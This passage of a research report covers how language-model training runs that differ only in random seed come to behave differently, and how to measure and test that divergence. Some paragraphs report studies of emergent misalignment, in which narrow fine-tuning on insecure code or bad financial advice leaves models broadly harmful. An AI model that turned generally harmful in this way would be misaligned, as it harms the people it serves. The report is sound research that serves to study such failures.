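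All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a small new output layer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that copies using syntax and copies relying on shared words lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. This separation explains why a copy would keep its rule, but it doesn't show why the copies disagree, because the two regions could have equal or slightly different losses.

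Some of the variation in scores between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. If two models are equally accurate overall but get different borderline cases right, their scores on a small test will differ by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, compared with an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Chance in the choice of test cases therefore accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance for the smaller model and 14 per cent for the larger.

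### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

Pretraining is much more expensive than fine-tuning, so repeated pretraining runs are scarce. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models in the Pythia family of small, openly released language models. With five existing models, this made ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training text, but the text and all the settings stayed the same.

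Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had spikes in their loss during training. The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Cohen's κ measures this agreement, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs would agree on a quarter of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. κ may overstate how different the models are, because a small change in probability can reverse the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

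Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, avoided that problem by comparing the probabilities directly. They trained five seeds at each model size and averaged the KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they began to use context, although every run's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed least on rare words, where they finished further apart than at initialisation.

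The slow return to agreement suggests an unfinished search, but two features of Pythia's training could also explain it. The learning rate falls during training, which would reduce random differences between runs even if they were all in one valley. The models also pass through their training text about once, so each further step brings new text, and the later agreement could come from more data as easily as from more time. For the smallest models, a third possibility is that the network cannot represent the true distribution of text, and different runs approximate it in different ways.

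### Skills that some runs learn and others miss

Average divergence between runs can hide the fact that one run has a skill another lacks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the saved checkpoints of the same Pythia runs for the point at which each could continue a repeated string of digits. The skill appeared abruptly in the runs that acquired it, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

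The skill depended on attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the skill and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the skill required. Repeated strings occur in ordinary text, so a model that can continue them should have a slightly lower loss than one that cannot. The runs that had not yet learned the skill had probably not reached an equally good solution, and for the larger models the disagreement disappeared with further training.

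Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. Every training question fit two rules equally well: moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" They differ on "The unicorn that can sing will dance", where only the main-clause rule gives "Will the unicorn that can sing dance?"

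On sentences that distinguish the two rules, models with six layers mostly scored close to 0 or 100 per cent, so most runs had settled on one rule or the other. Models with three layers clustered around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. The rest of the training data consisted of ordinary statements, and the researchers varied how many of these had a structure that encourages the main-clause rule. Runs learned that rule more often when more of the statements gave this indirect evidence for it, but some still learned the wrong rule when all of them did.

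Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues produced a similar split, but probably for a different reason. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some of the 80 runs learned to give a valid answer and others scored near zero. The loss on these questions also split into two groups, so the failing runs were worse at something their training rewarded. When questions made up more than 20 per cent, or the model was three times as large, every run learned to give a valid answer. The split was not visible in the overall training loss, whose values across the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak.

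### A difference fixed in pretraining

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Yang and Park generated statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appears only as a code number, so a model has to work out the map from the statements. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each on the new task of giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from both groups.

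The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, where chance is 6 per cent. Only 62 of the 278 runs exceeded 20.5 per cent, a threshold just above the best score among models never shown a statement linking the two groups. The other 216 had mostly learned the fine-tuning task itself, since median accuracy across all runs was 89 per cent on new questions of the trained kind.

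Pretraining losses still differed within the 5 per cent band, and runs with lower loss tended to do better. Yang and Park therefore fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same loss, to within 0.005. Scores still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent, and they correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining. The differences were therefore already present at equal loss, and further pretraining mostly preserved them.

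The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times. Neither the initial weights nor the data order set by the pretraining seed made a run good on its own. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

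Real language models show a smaller effect of the same kind. The researchers fine-tuned ten Pythia seeds on invented facts about which cities people live in and which countries those cities are in. They then tested the models on people whose country was never stated directly in the training data. Accuracy in naming the country ranged from 21 to 32 per cent across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 per cent at 410 million.

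### Measuring the entropy

We can estimate behavioural entropy by training K models that differ only in their seeds and giving them all the same probes, which are inputs outside the training distribution on which the behaviours of interest would differ. We then group the runs that respond alike and compute the entropy from each group's share of the runs. If 20 runs fall into groups of 11, 6 and 3, the shares are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which contribute 0.33, 0.36 and 0.28 nats. The total is 0.97 nats, and its exponential gives about 2.65 effective behaviours.

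An entropy estimate from few runs tends to be too low. If two behaviours are equally likely and you train only two models, the models match half the time, which gives an entropy of zero, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69 nats. The average is 0.35, half the true value. A standard correction adds (m − 1)/2K, where m is the number of groups observed and K is the number of runs. In the report's earlier example, it adds 0.05 nats and raises the estimate to 1.02, but the random error is larger, at about 0.11 nats.

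The correction does not help much with behaviours that no run has shown. A behaviour with a probability of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of being absent from all 20 runs, and even one with a probability of 14 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance. Missing a dangerous behaviour matters far more than a small error in the entropy.

Random outputs can make the estimate too high. Suppose two identical models each give an unsafe answer 10 per cent of the time, and a researcher draws ten answers from each. Exactly one of the models will give at least one unsafe answer 45 per cent of the time, so grouping models by whether they ever give an unsafe answer would often separate these two. Researchers can correct for this by drawing enough answers from every run to estimate its probabilities, and by counting only the between-run part of the entropy.

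The result also depends on the probes. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models would form a single group if the only probe were accuracy on ordinary examples. Adding probes can split a group but never merge two, so with enough probes every run ends up in its own group and the entropy reaches its maximum of ln K. A measured entropy therefore applies to a particular set of probes and grouping rule, which researchers should choose before seeing the results. Yang and Park sorted their runs into four tiers of 3, 12, 47 and 216 runs, which gives an entropy of 0.68 nats. Splitting the runs only at their 20.5 per cent threshold gives 0.53 nats. Neither figure captures every difference in behaviour, since two models with the same low score may give different wrong answers.

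Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of probes can matter. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model becomes harmful in general after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different rates of each kind, so grouping models by overall rate would hide these differences. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Probes far from the fine-tuning data could therefore miss differences between two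 models that closer probes would detect.

### Four tests of the cause

When training runs disagree, four interventions can help show why. They resemble physicists' tests on ice, which involved waiting longer, adding a catalyst or changing the material.

| Intervention | Expected if the search was unfinished | Expected if the objective is undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer, or lower the learning rate more slowly | Runs come to agree as their loss falls | Runs still disagree at equal loss |
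| Raise the noise, then lower it again | More runs reach the behaviour with the lower loss | Runs may switch behaviours, but the spread remains |
| Restart one run from another's solution | One solution has a lower loss under the same conditions | Both solutions have the same loss |
| Add data that distinguish the behaviours | Runs could have agreed without it | Runs agree only after this |

**Longer training.** The clearest example of longer training removing disagreement is the modular addition experiment by Opus and Lu. When the 16 networks trained on 40 per cent of the addition table had just memorised those examples, two networks gave the same answer to an unseen sum 2.3 per cent of the time, against 0.9 per cent for guessing. After further training on the same examples, the networks agreed on all 7,661 unseen sums, and almost all the behavioural entropy had disappeared.

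Persistent variation is harder to interpret, because the wait may have been too short, as it was for pure ice. Opus and Lu also trained 16 networks on 30 per cent of the table. None had reached lasting accuracy on unseen sums by epoch 30,000, but 11 had by epoch 40,000, when training ended. A researcher who stopped at 30,000 could easily have concluded that the data did not determine the answers.

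Shrinking variation between runs can also be misleading, because weight decay can bring runs together on a behaviour that the training loss does not favour. Researchers should check whether the training loss fell as the runs came to agree, and repeat the test with a different strength or form of weight decay. In single-pass pretraining, they also need to reuse old text for the extra steps, because new text would add data as well as training time. Measuring at several points in training helps, because runs can grow apart before they come together, as the Pythia models did.

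In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried raising the noise and annealing again on a 32-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A model could fit such data by giving bad advice only about money or by becoming harmful in general. The researchers tested 29 schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the learning rate and lowered it again. They were looking for one that led to the narrower solution, with similar or lower training loss but better behaviour on other subjects.

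Zhang and colleagues found no run that combined a lower loss with a clearly better alignment or harmlessness score. When they used 24 questions about harmful subjects, some runs with a lower loss seemed to score about 15 points better on a 100-point scale. With all 320 questions, the largest gap was about 2 points, so most of the apparent variation had come from using too few questions. They conclude that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that produce the same general misalignment.

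A null result like this does not show that the narrow solution is missing or has a higher loss. The runs lasted about 300 steps and covered one model and one dataset, and the noise may have been too weak to move the model out of its first valley. One way to check is to copy a trained model, raise the noise in each copy using a different data order, and see whether any copies change behaviour. If none do, the test provides little evidence about the objective. Noise that is too strong can erase what the model learned in pretraining, so that the second cooling starts from a different place. If the runs agree afterwards but their loss is no lower, the noise may have favoured one of several solutions with equal loss.

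If runs A and B behave differently, one can load B's final weights and continue training with A's data order and settings. The most informative measurement is each solution's loss on the same data with the same penalties. If B's loss is lower, A had not finished. If training stays at B's solution, that is only weak evidence that the two are tied, because training can also stay at a solution slightly worse than one it cannot reach.

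The comparison of losses has to be very precise. Suppose the behaviours matter for one training example in 100,000, and B's loss on those examples is lower by 2 nats. Its average loss is then lower by only 0.00002 nats. Yang and Park matched losses to within 0.005, which would miss this difference. The objective favours B, but so weakly that other influences may determine the outcome in any realistic run. Evaluating both models on only the relevant examples makes the difference much easier to detect.

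Yang and Park transferred only part of a good model's solution, its internal activity in one layer, to two models that generalised badly. They continued pretraining the two models while also training that layer's activity to be more like the good model's. When they kept this extra training objective during fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed test rose from below 10 per cent to 28 and 27 per cent. Training the same models to imitate the good model's outputs brought no improvement. Poor models could therefore hold a better internal representation than the one they had found. But when the researchers removed the extra objective during fine-tuning, one model reached 20 per cent and then fell back to 13, so the fine-tuning loss alone did not maintain the higher accuracy.

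Such a transfer needs a control because it changes the objective and can carry information as well as help the search. In the smaller Pythia model, the worst seed scored 22 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Pulling it towards its own original activity raised the score to 26 per cent, and pulling it towards the activity of a better seed raised it to 40 per cent, so only the last 14 points depended on the other run.

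In the question-forming task, new examples that distinguish the two rules would make the objective favor one of them. If runs keep disagreeing despite longer training and renewed noise, but agree once they have such examples, the original objective probably did not determine which rule a run would learn.

The test can fail when the missing data come too late. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statement linking cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models passed the 20.5 per cent threshold. Yang and Park then trained such models on statements linking the two groups, and none of 25 runs passed. Of the 278 models that had seen linking statements from the beginning, 62 passed. The gap in the data had led the models to build two separate maps, and later training did not merge them. An ambiguity that began in the objective had become frozen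 disorder. The new data should therefore go into fresh runs as well as existing ones.

New data can also remove disagreement between runs that was not caused by an undetermined objective. In the binary perceptron, extra examples can make the only solution easier to find. Opus and Lu's networks may show something similar. With 30 per cent of the table, 11 of 16 networks generalised, and with 40 per cent all 16 did, but the two sets of runs also used different selections of examples.

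Superficial features of the new data are another possible cause. When Li and colleagues changed the format of fine-tuning data but kept its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data.

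A fair comparison would therefore test two additions to the training data, equal in size and format, only one of which contains examples that distinguish the behaviours. If both additions make the runs agree, the original disagreement probably came from the search. If only the distinguishing examples make the runs agree, and they also do so in fresh runs, the original data probably did not determine the behaviour.
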